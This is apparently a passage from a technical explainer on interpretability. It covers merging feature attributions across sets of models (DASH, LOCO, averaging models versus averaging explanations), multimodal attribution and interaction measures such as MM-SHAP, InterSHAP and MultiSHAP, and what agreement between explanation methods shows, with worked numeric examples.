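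| DASH | 0.977 | 0.591 |
| 30 models that differ only in their random seeds | 0.978 | 0.576 |

Retraining the model with different random seeds worked as well as DASH, so the independence of the models probably matters more than the selection steps. The gain was much larger on a real breast cancer dataset with many correlated measurements, where stability was 0.376 for the best single model and 0.925 for DASH. On this dataset, DASH also did better than simple retraining.

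Another experiment supports the idea that importance concentrates on one feature. As a single model grew, the most important feature in a correlated group took a larger share of the group's importance. Averaging independent models with the same total number of trees kept that share constant.

The proposed mechanism is less certain. In the simplest linear version of boosting, a partial fit to the tax return makes the bank account the better predictor of the remaining error, so the next step would switch to the bank account. The large model was also the least stable method when the features were uncorrelated, scoring 0.955 compared with 0.973 for DASH. No feature in that test had a correlated substitute, so some of the instability must have another cause, perhaps overfitting.

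Stable rankings aren't necessarily correct. Caraker and colleagues defined true importance as split equally among correlated features, which is the result DASH aims to produce. They acknowledge that if a model uses only one of two correlated features, an explanation in which the other doesn't matter is legitimate.

DASH also reports how much the models disagree about each feature, by dividing the spread of the feature's SHAP values across models by its average importance. For the two income models, the spread and the average importance are both 5 for each record, so the ratio is 1. This ratio lets the reader see that the merged −5 is an average of differing values, here −10 and 0, rather than of two values of −5.

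### Keeping only the shared orderings

A more cautious merge reports that one feature matters more than another only if every good model ranks them that way. In Li's table, all five models rank inquiries first and credit history second, but they disagree about the order of the last two features. The merged explanation would therefore keep the first two places and leave the last two features unranked relative to each other. If the rankings were random, all five models would order a given pair of features the same way only one time in 16. They agree on five of the six pairs, which is good evidence of a common pattern.

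This rule gives no ordering for the two income models, since each ranks a different record first. The plain average gives both records −5, as if each model had scored them as equally important.

However, a single unusual model can remove an ordering that all the others share, and adding more models can never restore it. Few orderings would remain for the 32 graph networks for street scenes, because their rankings were almost unrelated. The result also depends on *ε*, because a higher tolerance admits more models. Even if all the trained models agree, the Rashomon set might contain a model that nobody trained and that disagrees with them.

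### Merging verbal explanations

Li extends the idea of a Rashomon set from models to explanations in words. An explanation belongs to the set if it is close to the true relationships in the data and if a model given the explanation makes nearly the best possible predictions. The final explanation combines the members of the set.

Li uses a language model in three roles to find such explanations. The model first writes an explanation of the outcomes in the training data, then uses it to make predictions, and finally revises the instructions to make the explanation and the predictions agree. The cycle repeats until the prediction error stops changing. Several cycles run in parallel from differently worded instructions, and each round hides a random 20% of the features. This prevents the model from always giving the same explanation based on the strongest feature.

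Words can express conditions that a list of numbers can't, for example, that missed payments matter only for people with short credit histories. Accurate explanations can also help with prediction. When GPT-4o predicted the artificial credit scores, its typical error (root mean square) was 5.97 points without an explanation, 3.36 with a slightly wrong one and 0.81 with the correct one.

But good predictions don't prove that an explanation is correct. Li's proof that the set isn't empty assumes that a badly inaccurate explanation can't lead to nearly optimal predictions, and correlated features can make this assumption false. If incomes have a standard deviation of £15,000, a model that follows the incorrect explanation "only the tax return matters" and ignores the bank account still accounts for about 98% of the variation in income, close to the 99% possible with both records. Rewording the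 instructions may not fix this, because every explanation comes from the same language model and may share its mistakes.

### Explaining the averaged model

All these methods explain each model first and then merge the explanations. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) instead recommends averaging the models' predictions and then explaining the averaged model. Its goal is to learn about the data, for instance which proteins are related to obesity, rather than about any one model's decisions.

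Their main example is a measure called LOCO (leave one covariate out). It retrains the model without feature *j* and records how much the expected loss rises:

$$\psi(j) = L(f^{-j}) - L(f)$$

The true importance is this difference for the best possible models. In the income example, the best model is roughly the average of the two records. Their errors are independent, so averaging the records halves the mean squared error from 4 to 2. Without the tax return, only the bank account remains and the error is 4, so the tax return's true importance is 2.

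| | Error with both records available | Error without the tax return | Importance of the tax return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Model B | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Averaged model | 2 | 4 | 2 |

When model A is retrained without the tax return, it uses the bank account instead and its error stays at 4. Model B never used the tax return. The tax return's importance is therefore zero for both models, and averaging the two gives zero. Explaining the averaged model gives the correct importance of 2.

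Paillard and colleagues express the general argument in terms of excess risk, which is a model's expected loss minus that of the best possible model. If *E* is the excess risk of the full model and *E*^(−*j*) that of the model without feature *j*, then

$$\text{estimated } \psi(j) - \text{true } \psi(j) = E^{-j} - E + \text{sampling noise}$$

In the example, *E* is 2 and *E*^(−*j*) is 0, so each model's estimate is too low by 2. Averaging the estimates over many models can reduce the noise, but it doesn't change the average excess risk. Averaging the models' predictions does reduce the excess risk. For squared error, this follows from the identity that Rieger and Hansen used for explanations, but here the errors can be measured because the true outcomes are known.

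For *B* models with a correlation of *ρ* between their predictions, Paillard and colleagues find that explaining the averaged model multiplies the error in importance, apart from noise, by

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{B}$$

With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.55. Adding more models can't bring it below 0.5, so models that differ more are more useful.

This exact factor requires an assumption that the main argument doesn't. Averaging removes random differences between models but not the systematic error they share, so the factor holds only if that shared error is equally large with and without the feature. Lower excess risk also doesn't guarantee a better estimate of importance. If *E* and *E*^(−*j*) are both 3, they cancel and the estimate is correct. If averaging lowers them to 1 and 2, the estimate is too high by 1 even though both models have improved.

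### Evidence from benchmarks and blood proteins

The experiments suggest that such cases are uncommon. Paillard and colleagues compared the two approaches over 100 repetitions on three artificial formulas, each with 20 features, many of them irrelevant or nearly so. With LOCO, explaining the averaged model gave smaller errors in importance on all three formulas and separated relevant from irrelevant features more accurately. Averaging the importances sometimes gave estimates that varied less between repetitions.

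They also ran a test on data for 50 genes from 572 breast cancer patients. Ten of the genes had known links to the cancer's subtype, and the researchers shuffled the values of the other 40 between patients to remove any real connection to it. The ten linked genes appeared earlier in the averaged model's ranking.

The largest application used data from 46,382 participants in UK Biobank, a health research database, to predict body mass index from blood proteins. The researchers kept the 50 of 2,922 proteins with the strongest individual links to body mass index and trained ten boosted-tree models on them. The averaged model explained 62% of the variation, compared with an average of 54% for the individual models.

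Both approaches identified well-known proteins such as leptin, which regulates appetite. Explaining the averaged model also gave clear importance to IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, two proteins related to insulin and body fat. When the researchers averaged the importances instead, the error bars for these two proteins largely overlapped with zero.

The result makes biological sense, but there is no known correct ranking to compare it with. The comparison may also favour the averaged model because the ten models had very different settings and some may have predicted poorly. Dropping the weak ones first, as DASH does, might have improved the averaged importances.

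The advantage depends on the measure of importance. It was also large for SAGE, which uses Shapley values to divide a model's predictive performance among its features. It was barely visible for permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values and records how much the error rises. Permutation importance uses the same model before and after the shuffle, so the model's excess risk appears in both error measurements and largely cancels.

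### When both approaches give the same answer

For some attribution methods, the order makes no difference. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, and the same is true of integrals. As Paillard and colleagues show, Integrated Gradients therefore gives

$$IG_i\!\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_b f_b\right) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_b IG_i(f_b)$$

as long as every model has the same baseline. Methods with this property are linear in the model. They include the plain gradient, gradient times input, and Shapley values computed from the models' outputs with the same background data. In the income example, the average of (−10, 0) and (0, −10) is exactly the attribution for a model that averages the two records.

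The equality also holds for heatmaps. If nine image classifiers recognise a dog by its head and a tenth by its leash, the leash appears in the average of their Integrated Gradients heatmaps at about a tenth of its original brightness. The averaged heatmap is correct for the averaged classifier, but it could mislead someone checking the tenth.

After many common processing steps, the average of the models' explanations no longer equals the explanation of the averaged model. If one model gives a feature +4 and another −4, the averaged model gives it 0, but averaging the absolute values gives 4. Ranking the features or rescaling each list before averaging can also change the result, so Vascotto and colleagues' merged lists don't explain an averaged model. Grad-CAM isn't linear either, because it sets negative values to zero.

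Linearity also resolves an apparent conflict between two of the papers. Caraker and colleagues say their results challenge earlier advice from Paillard's group to explain a single ensemble, but they tested one boosted model with 2,000 trees, each trained on the errors of the previous ones, not an average of separately trained models. DASH averages SHAP values before taking absolute values, so if all its models use the same background data, it gives the same result as explaining their averaged prediction.

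This equality can also make a merged explanation useful to an individual applicant. If the bank replaces models A and B with their average, the attribution of −5 to each record faithfully explains the averaged model's estimate, and correcting either record by £1,000 will change that estimate by £500.

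## Merging explanations across images, text and other data

The explanations merged so far have all covered the same features. A heatmap of a scan and a list of important words in a letter cover different features, so a user has to join them into one longer list instead of averaging them. The right way to join them depends on how the model combines the types of data.

### Separate models combined by a weighted sum

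Suppose a hospital has one model that estimates the risk of pneumonia from a chest scan and another that estimates it from the clinical note. The final estimate is 0.6 times the first plus 0.4 times the second. For one patient, the scan model gives 0.80, compared with 0.30 for an average scan. The note model gives 0.60, compared with 0.40 for an average note. The final estimate is 0.72, which is 0.38 above the average patient's 0.34.

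To explain the gap, we multiply each attribution by its model's weight and put the results in one list:

| Feature | Attribution in its own model | Weight | Joined attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haze in the right lung | +0.45 | 0.6 | +0.27 |
| Left lung | +0.05 | 0.6 | +0.03 |
| "Cough" | +0.30 | 0.4 | +0.12 |
| "No fever" | −0.10 | 0.4 | −0.04 |

The joined attributions add up to 0.38. If both lists come from a method that is linear in the model, such as SHAP or Integrated Gradients, the joined attributions are exactly what the method would give for the combined model.

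Dividing each list by the sum of its absolute values before applying the weights would distort the result. "Cough" would count for 56% as much as the haze instead of 44%, and a note with almost no effect on its model would look as important as one with a large effect. The method also needs fixed weights. If another network sets the weights for each patient, perhaps giving a blurred scan less weight, the joined list doesn't show what led to those weights.

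This design is easy to explain, but it can be less accurate. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *MSCR*, list results for models that recognise emotions, events and actions from sound and video. Combining the predictions of separately trained models beat ordinary joint training in all five comparisons, by 4 to 10 percentage points. On four sentiment tasks that included text, ordinary joint training did better by 2 to 6 points. The paper's own method of joint training beat the combined predictions in all nine comparisons.

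### One model that mixes the modalities

A jointly trained model can produce an interaction, the part of an output that needs both modalities. For example, if a model outputs 0 with neither modality, 0.2 with only the image, 0.3 with only the text and 0.9 with both, the interaction is 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.4.

If the image comes first, it adds 0.2. If it comes second, it adds 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. The text adds 0.3 or 0.7, for a Shapley value of 0.5. The interaction is

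$$0.9 - 0.2 - 0.3 + 0 = 0.4$$

Each Shapley value contains half of this interaction, which is why both are 0.2 higher than the output for that modality alone. The Shapley values do not show that the interaction exists, as a comparison with a purely additive model makes clear:

| | Image only | Text only | Both | Shapley value of image | Shapley value of text | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
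| Mixing model | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Additive model | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |

Two summary measures build on these quantities. MM-SHAP, which Parcalabescu and Frank introduced in 2023, gives each modality's share of the total attribution. With φ_j as the Shapley value of input token *j*, where a token is a piece of text or a patch of the image, the text's share is

$$\text{text share} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j| + \sum_{j \in \text{image}} |\phi_j|}$$

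If we treat each modality as one token, the text's share is 0.5/0.9, or 56%, for both models in the table. InterSHAP measures the interaction's share instead. It separates the interaction from each modality's own effect, then divides the interaction's size by the sum of all three sizes. This gives 0.4/(0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4), or 44%, for the mixing model and 0 for the additive one.

### The case against separate explanations

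*Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) argues that researchers should stop using explanations made for one modality to interpret multimodal models. Its main example is a model that diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a clinical report. A heatmap marks areas of the lungs, and a separate text explanation marks several words in the report. Together they suggest that the model used both the X-ray and the report, but it relied on the phrase "common cold" and ignored the X-ray.

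Part of this problem comes from how software displays heatmaps. If a model ignores the X-ray, every pixel's gradient and Shapley value are zero. Tiny values look like strong evidence only if the software stretches each heatmap to full brightness. Showing both modalities on one scale would reveal the shortcut, but it wouldn't distinguish the two models in the table. Agarwal's argument is therefore strongest for interactions.

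Agarwal proposes three requirements for multimodal explanations. One is that an explanation must respond when a modality disappears. If replacing modality *m* with a neutral reference changes the output by Δ*f_m* and the explanation of that modality by Δ*E_m*, then

$$\Delta E_m \ge \alpha\,\Delta f_m - \beta$$

where *α* is a positive constant and *β* is a tolerance of zero or more. Agarwal intends this to expose cases like the ignored X-ray, but the inequality can't do so. If removing the X-ray changes nothing, the right-hand side is zero or negative, and any heatmap passes. The rule would also need an upper limit on how much the explanation may change.

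Removing one modality at a time can also miss evidence that appears in both modalities, just as occlusion assigned no importance to either loan guarantor.

The other two requirements are faithfulness and stability. For faithfulness, keeping only the highlighted parts of a modality should preserve the output, and removing them should change it substantially. For stability, small changes to one modality should have little effect on the explanation of any modality. In an example from Agarwal, a slight change to a photograph left a model's caption the same, but "memes" then ranked above "puppy" in a concept-based explanation.

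### How much vision-language models relied on text

In their 2024 study that applied CC-SHAP to four vision-language models, each with seven billion parameters, Parcalabescu and Frank also measured modality shares. The text's share when the models answered questions about pictures was:

| Model | Text's share |
|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85% |

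The text's share fell by 1 to 30 percentage points when the models explained their answers. Earlier vision-language models, which matched pictures with text but did not generate it, were more balanced.

A text share of 97% doesn't prove that a model ignores the picture, because the text includes the question and instructions the model needs in order to answer. Parcalabescu and Frank's accuracy tests are more direct evidence. When the models were given a correct caption and an altered one together, they chose the correct one 79% to 88% of the time. When they were given one caption at a time, their accuracies were only 50%, 56%, 59% and 76%, where guessing would score 50%. Parcalabescu and Frank explain the gap by noting that a model given both captions can often pick the more natural sentence without using the picture.

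Some of the gap has another cause, at least for BakLLaVA, which rejected every caption it judged. The newest model, mPLUG-Owl3, had the lowest text share and the highest accuracy on both tests. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current models.

### Interactions between sound and video

Chen and colleagues used InterSHAP to check whether their training method made models combine sound and video more. The method penalises a model if replacing one modality with data from another example changes the prediction a lot. It also penalises the model unless its joint prediction is clearly better than the average of two single-modality predictions. They compared their method with MCR, an earlier method that only balances the modalities.

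| Task | Interaction share with MCR | Interaction share with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions (CREMA-D) | 5.2% | 10.3% |
| Events (AVE) | 4.7% | 9.2% |
| Actions (UCF101) | 12.1% | 18.2% |

The interaction share increased on every task but stayed below a fifth. By this measure, adding up the separate effects of sound and video would account for most of the models' behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also counted how often the joint prediction was right when both single-modality predictors were wrong. On the emotion task, this recovery rate rose from 10% to 18% with one type of network and from 6% to 10% with another. They treat recovery as a sign of interaction, but simply averaging the two predictions can produce it too. Suppose a person is angry. The voice predictor gives fear 0.40, anger 0.35 and sadness 0.25, and the face predictor gives fear 0.15, anger 0.40 and sadness 0.45. Both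 are wrong, but anger has the highest average, at 0.375. InterSHAP is better evidence for their claim, because simple averaging has an InterSHAP score of zero.

### Interactions between patches and words

An interaction share doesn't show which parts of the image and text interact. Wang and Wang (2025), in *MultiSHAP*, compute an interaction for every pair of an image patch and a word or piece of a word. For patch *i*, word *j* and a set *S* of other features that remain visible, they calculate

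$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)$$

where *v* is the model's output when it receives only the listed features. This is the same calculation that gave 0.4 above. They average it over many random sets *S*, and the result is a table with a row for each patch and a column for each word. A positive value means that the pair adds more together than separately, which they call synergy. They call a negative value suppression.

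The main summary is the synergy ratio, the sum of the positive values divided by the sum of all absolute values. If the positive values in a table add up to 47 and the negative ones to −36, the ratio is 0.57.

High synergy can accompany wrong answers. One model misidentified the white top of a bottle as orange, with a synergy ratio of 0.62, because the question interacted strongly with colourful objects elsewhere in the fridge. The same model correctly answered "no" when asked whether both dogs in a picture were white, with a ratio of only 0.41. The word "white" had negative interactions with the white dog, which would otherwise have been evidence for "yes".

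The medical test used a model that diagnoses rare genetic diseases from a photograph of the face and a text question. Wang and Wang compared three syndromes whose effects on the face differ in how recognisable they are:

| Syndrome | Facial features | Patients | Average synergy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornelia de Lange | Highly distinctive | 447 | 0.61 |
| Noonan | Recognisable but variable | 207 | 0.59 |
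| Angelman | Less distinctive | 160 | 0.54 |

For a correctly diagnosed patient with Cornelia de Lange syndrome, the strongest positive interactions were around the eyes, between the eyebrows and above the upper lip, where doctors look for signs of the syndrome. Another patient with the same syndrome had negative interactions around the eyes and mouth, and the model wrongly diagnosed Robinow syndrome.

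The order of the three ratios fits the idea that the model combines image and text more when the face is informative, but that order would occur by chance one time in six. A table of pure noise would have a ratio of about 0.5, since about half its values would be positive. The averages for the whole disease database and for a set of everyday photographs were both 0.52, so they are weak evidence of synergy. Wang and Wang also did not remove the highest-scoring pairs to check whether the diagnosis depended on them.

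### Synergy, redundancy and conflict

A negative interaction can mean that two features are redundant or that they conflict. Suppose an image patch and a word each raise a score by 0.6 alone, and together they also raise it by 0.6. They are redundant, and their interaction is −0.6. If each raises the score by 0.3 alone but they have no effect together, they conflict, and their interaction is again −0.6. Redundant evidence makes a prediction safer because one feature can replace the other, whereas conflicting evidence makes it less certain.

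Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*, add a score for redundancy. In a single context, let *g* be the score gained from both features together and *h* the larger of their separate gains. The redundancy score is

$$\frac{\max(0, \min(g, h))}{1 + |g - h|}$$

For real inputs, the numerator and the |*g* − *h*| in the denominator are each averaged over several contexts before dividing. The redundant pair scores 0.6 and the conflicting pair scores 0. However, a patch that adds 0.6, paired with a word that adds nothing, also scores 0.6, because the formula uses only the larger separate gain. A high score therefore doesn't show that either feature could replace the other. Replacing *h* in the numerator with the smaller gain would fix this case.

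Their model has separate parts, called experts, for evidence from one modality, for synergy and for redundancy. Another network weights the experts' predictions for each input. Kim and colleagues limit the number of pairs by first using gradients and attention (the model's internal weights for passing information between tokens) to find the most important features in each modality, then computing interactions only among those.

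One example is the film *Four Minutes*, about a pianist in prison. In an ordinary model, the text explanation marked words about music, while the heatmap of the poster mostly marked a face. The new model gave more importance to the piano in the poster, and its explanation listed pairs of image patches and words.

To test the scores, Kim and colleagues took pairs from the top 10% of features and removed 5% of those pairs, chosen either at random or by interaction score. A lower result means the removed pairs mattered more.

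| Task | Nothing removed | Random pairs | Highest synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres (F1 score) | 0.679 | 0.570 | 0.560 |
| App screens (accuracy) | 0.548 | 0.514 | 0.479 |
| Hate speech (accuracy) | 0.7004 | 0.6796 | 0.6798 |

They report that removing the highest-scoring pairs caused a larger drop on all three tasks, but their figures show no difference for synergy on the hate speech task. For redundancy, removing these pairs did cause a larger drop on all three, though the difference on app screens was only 0.7 percentage points. That would be two screens if the test set had 292, a size consistent with all the accuracies they report for that task.

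The test also doesn't isolate interactions. Kim and colleagues argue that it does, because all the pairs come from the same group of important features. But features within the top 10% can still differ in importance, and the highest-scoring pairs may contain more important features. A better test would remove each feature separately, then both together, and check whether the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects.

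### Many patches and few words

An image can be divided into any number of patches, and that number affects the modality shares. Suppose a model outputs 1 if it has both a word and an image, and 0 otherwise. If we treat the image as one feature, the word and the image each get a Shapley value of ½. If we divide the image into three patches and the model needs all of them, each of the four features gets ¼, so the image's share rises to 75%. If any one patch is enough, the image's share falls to 25%, because when features are added in random order, the word usually comes after at least one patch and gets the credit for changing the output.

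Parcalabescu and Frank reduce this effect by using more, smaller patches when the text is longer. In the tests of models that generate text, most inputs had 36 patches, compared with 16 in the earlier tests. Adjusting the number of patches stops the image from getting a larger share just because it has more features, but the result still depends on how many patches the model needs. InterSHAP avoids the problem by treating each modality as one feature, but it gives no detail within a modality.

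### Removing a modality

All these calculations need the model's output when part of the input is missing, but most models aren't designed to accept partial input. Agarwal suggests a neutral reference such as a blank image or empty text. Wang and Wang set missing patches to zero and replace missing words with a placeholder. Kim and colleagues set the model's internal representation of a feature to zero.

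Each substitute can introduce information of its own. Healthy lungs look dark on an X-ray because they contain air, so a black patch over a hazy area may look like evidence of health. A blank image may also resemble nothing in the training data, a problem it shares with deletion tests for heatmaps.

Another option is to replace a patient's scan with another patient's. Chen and colleagues make this kind of swap during training, using the model's internal representations. Each half of the input remains realistic, but the combination may be impossible, such as a child's scan with a note about an elderly man. Interventional Shapley values can have the same problem.

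The choice of substitute can change the interaction share considerably. Suppose we use other patients' data instead of blanks in the earlier mixing model. The average output might then be 0.1 when we replace both modalities and 0.4 when we keep either the image or the text alone. The interaction would be 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.2, which is 25% of the total gain of 0.8, compared with 44% with blanks.

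### Cancelling signs and the scale of the output

InterSHAP averages each interaction over many inputs before it drops the sign. Suppose a sarcastic voice lowers the score for positive words by 0.4 in half the clips, while a warm voice raises it by 0.4 in the other half. The average interaction is zero, although sound and text interact in every clip. The low interaction shares for sound and video could therefore be underestimates. Dropping the sign for each clip before averaging would prevent this, but random errors would then add up instead of cancelling.

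MM-SHAP has the opposite problem because it adds absolute values. If two image patches contribute +0.3 and −0.3 and the text contributes +0.2, the image's share is 75%, even though the patches' contributions add up to zero. In longer answers, positive and negative contributions can also cancel, because MM-SHAP averages each input's contribution over the answer's words before taking absolute values.

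Interactions also depend on the scale of the output. Suppose the odds of a disease are 1 to 81 without any evidence, and that the scan and the note each multiply them by nine. The two effects add in the log odds, so there is no interaction on that scale. In probabilities, however, the output is about 0.01 with neither, 0.1 with either one and 0.5 with both, which gives an interaction of 0.31. Two researchers who use different scales could therefore disagree about whether the same model combines its modalities.

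### Cost

With two modalities, InterSHAP needs four versions of each input, and with five it needs 32. Analyzing pairs of small features, such as an image patch and a word, takes far more computation. An image with 49 patches and a question of eight words has about 10¹⁷ possible combinations. Wang and Wang sampled 128 sets for each input, which took 70 seconds on a laptop, or almost ten hours for 500 inputs.

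Kim and colleagues save time by leaving out less important features and sampling only four contexts per pair in one of their experiments. Leaving out features can miss one that has little importance in the first step but matters in combination with another. Both methods also score only pairs, but the question about the two white dogs depends on at least two parts of the image and two words, "both" and "white".

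### How researchers evaluate multimodal explanations

Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025), in *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, reviewed studies from January 2020 to January 2024 that explained attention-based models, mostly with several types of input. They found 81 evaluations of explanations in 52 studies:

| Type of evaluation | Number |
|---|---|
| Qualitative judgement, often of a few examples | 47 |
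| Automatic measure | 26 |
| User study | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

None of the automatic measures quantified interactions between modalities, and none of the studies used the weight randomisation test. Eighteen of the 26 automatic evaluations counted as tests of faithfulness, but some of these compared a model's written explanation with one written by a person, which measures plausibility.

The three user studies add little evidence about multimodal explanations. In one, people mainly judged the quality of summaries, and in another they rated a dialogue system's answers. Only the third asked people to rate explanations directly, and its model compared only pieces of text.

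## What agreement between explanations shows

People often take matching explanations as a sign that the explanations are right, but a match is weaker evidence if the methods tend to make the same mistakes. If LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all give debt as the main reason for a refused loan, for example, the second and third explanations may add little to the first.

### The case for trusting agreement

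The argument for relying on agreement comes from experimental science. *Robustness analysis versus reliable process reasoning* (2014), a review of a book on scientific observation, states that different, independent means of observation would be very unlikely to produce the same wrong result.

Suppose three explanation methods each have a 70% chance of correctly answering a yes-or-no question, such as whether debt lowered an applicant's score. Before anyone runs the methods, both answers are equally likely. If the methods' errors are independent, all three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and all three are wrong 2.7% of the time (0.3³). When all three agree, their answer is therefore right about 93% of the time (0.343/(0.343 + 0.027)).

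If the second and third methods always reproduce the first one's answer, their agreement adds no evidence, and the probability that the answer is right stays at 70%. If the three methods instead share a single outcome half the time and are independent the other half, they are all right 52% of the time and all wrong 16% of the time, so an answer they agree on is right with probability 76%.

| Three methods | How often all three agree | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
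|---|---|---|
| 70% accurate, independent | 37% | 93% |
| 70% accurate, sharing half their outcomes | 69% | 76% |
| 70% accurate, always the same | 100% | 70% |
| 88% accurate, independent | 68% | 99.7% |

The second and fourth rows have almost the same rate of agreement, but an answer the methods agree on is much more reliable in the fourth. Methods can agree often because they are accurate or because they make the same mistakes, and the rate of agreement doesn't show which.

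Agreement is stronger evidence when the question has many possible answers. If the methods pick the most important of ten features, and wrong picks are spread evenly over the other nine, only about one unanimous answer in 1,000 is wrong. Real errors are rarely spread so evenly, because methods may mostly pick a feature that correlates with the right one. For example, they may pick monthly salary when the right answer is annual income.

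What agreement shows also depends on how likely the conclusion was beforehand. If an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model uses postcodes, and three independent methods, each 70% accurate, all find that it does, the auditor should raise that estimate to only 59%.

### Varied evidence in the philosophy of science

Philosophers have studied this kind of reasoning for decades. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), Wimsatt described how scientists use several methods of measurement to "triangulate" on one phenomenon. In a passage quoted by Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen, Wimsatt says the methods must be at least partly independent, and warns of "a kind of illusory robustness" when people assume independence without good evidence.

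The variety-of-evidence thesis holds that varied evidence supports a hypothesis more than evidence of one kind does. Hartmann and Bovens (2001) tested this in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*, using a probability model of instruments that may be unreliable. In *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann (2002) compared repeated measurements with other ways of confirming a hypothesis. According to Claveau and Grenier's summary of the results, varied evidence did not always provide more support.

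A simplified version of the model shows how this can happen. Suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct at first, and that an instrument has a 20% chance of being perfectly reliable. Otherwise it answers at random, with a 10% chance of "yes" each time. Two "yes" results from one instrument make it 96% likely that "yes" is correct, while one "yes" from each of two independent instruments makes it only 92% likely. A random instrument would rarely give "yes" twice in a row, so the repetition is evidence that the instrument is reliable.

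Claveau (2013) objected in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that unreliable sources may be systematically biased instead of random. If an unreliable instrument always repeats its first answer, a second reading adds nothing. In the example, two positive results from one instrument then make "yes" only 78% likely, and two instruments are once again better than one. Claveau's assumption fits many explanation methods better than randomness does. Integrated Gradients gives the same result every time on the same model, input and baseline, so running it twice can reveal a software fault but not a bad baseline.

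Claveau also found that greater independence doesn't always mean stronger support, although Claveau and Grenier note that the exceptions in this model arise only when the sources are very likely to be unreliable. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) points out that in both models an unreliable instrument gives completely irrelevant information. An unreliable explanation method usually gives some relevant information. LIME with too few samples, for example, may rank the top two features correctly and the rest badly.

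On the philosopher Jonah Schupbach's account, which doesn't rely on statistical independence, a new method adds support if its result helps rule out a rival explanation for the agreement so far. Suppose that gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline both give a dog's black ear no importance. The ear may not matter, or both methods may give it zero because its pixels are black. Another method with a black baseline can't distinguish these possibilities, but Integrated Gradients with a grey baseline can. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) examines the limits of Schupbach's account when the agreeing sources are models instead of experiments.

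### Shared errors

The similarity of two explanations depends only on the errors that they don't share. Let *T* be the true attribution of a feature, and suppose that two methods estimate it as

$$E_1 = T + b + e_1 \quad\text{and}\quad E_2 = T + b + e_2$$

Here *b* is a bias that both methods have, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ are random errors with an average of zero, a variance of *s* and a correlation of *r*. Subtracting one estimate from the other removes both *T* and *b*, which leaves *e*₁ − *e*₂. The average squared difference is

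$$\mathbb{E}[(E_1 - E_2)^2] = s + s - 2rs = 2s(1-r)$$

The average squared error of each estimate, however, is *b*² + *s*. If the bias is zero, two methods with *s* = 1 and *r* = 0 have an average squared difference of 2, and so do two methods with *s* = 10 and *r* = 0.9. The two pairs agree equally well, but the average squared error is ten times as large in the second pair.

Averaging doesn't reduce the second pair's error much either. The averaged estimate has a mean squared error of *b*² + *s*(1 + *r*)/2, which is 0.5 for the first pair and 9.5 for the second.

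The bias can be large without affecting the similarity. If the refused applicant wants a comparison with the average applicant but two programs both compare the applicant with a blank form, both will be wrong about income by 40 points and agree perfectly. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* describes the same danger in families of scientific models. A result may hold in every model and still be false, because all the models share the false assumption that produces it.

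Disagreement gives firmer information about error than agreement does. If two methods estimate the same quantity, and one gives income −10 and the other −4, at least one must be wrong by 3 or more. By the error identity for merged explanations, the spread between explanations is a lower limit on their average error, but agreement places no upper limit on that error.

### Methods that share mathematics

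Some methods agree because they perform the same calculation. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved this for gradient times input and the basic version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP uses each unit's output divided by its input in place of the slope that the gradient uses.

Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive inputs on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The slope and the ratio are therefore both 1 for a positive input and both 0 for a negative one, so the two methods give identical attributions in any network whose only non-linear units are ReLUs. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) reaches the same conclusion in a different way. With other kinds of unit, the ratio can become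 very large when the input is near zero, and Ancona and colleagues found that LRP then failed to give meaningful results.

Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, LRP, DeepLIFT and occlusion provably give the same results on a linear model when absence means a value of zero. In a shallow network that classified film reviews, the five were equivalent in practice. That agreement reflects the fact that each word contributes to the network's output almost independently of the others. But once someone has run one of the five methods on such a network, the other four add little information about a word's contribution.

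SmoothGrad and C-LIME, the variant of LIME that uses the same neighbourhood, also agree on average. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved this by deriving one formula for the expected result of both:

$$\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a))$$

Here *a* is a noisy copy of the input, Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise and *f* is the model. If the noise is independent across features, this is the covariance between each feature and the output, divided by the variance of that feature's noise.

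The proof requires SmoothGrad and C-LIME to use the same Gaussian noise. It doesn't cover standard LIME, which by default divides continuous features into ranges before fitting the line. When the proof's conditions hold, any difference between SmoothGrad and C-LIME comes from having too few samples. Comparing them is therefore a good way to check whether the sample is large enough, but it can't show whether the amount of noise was sensible.

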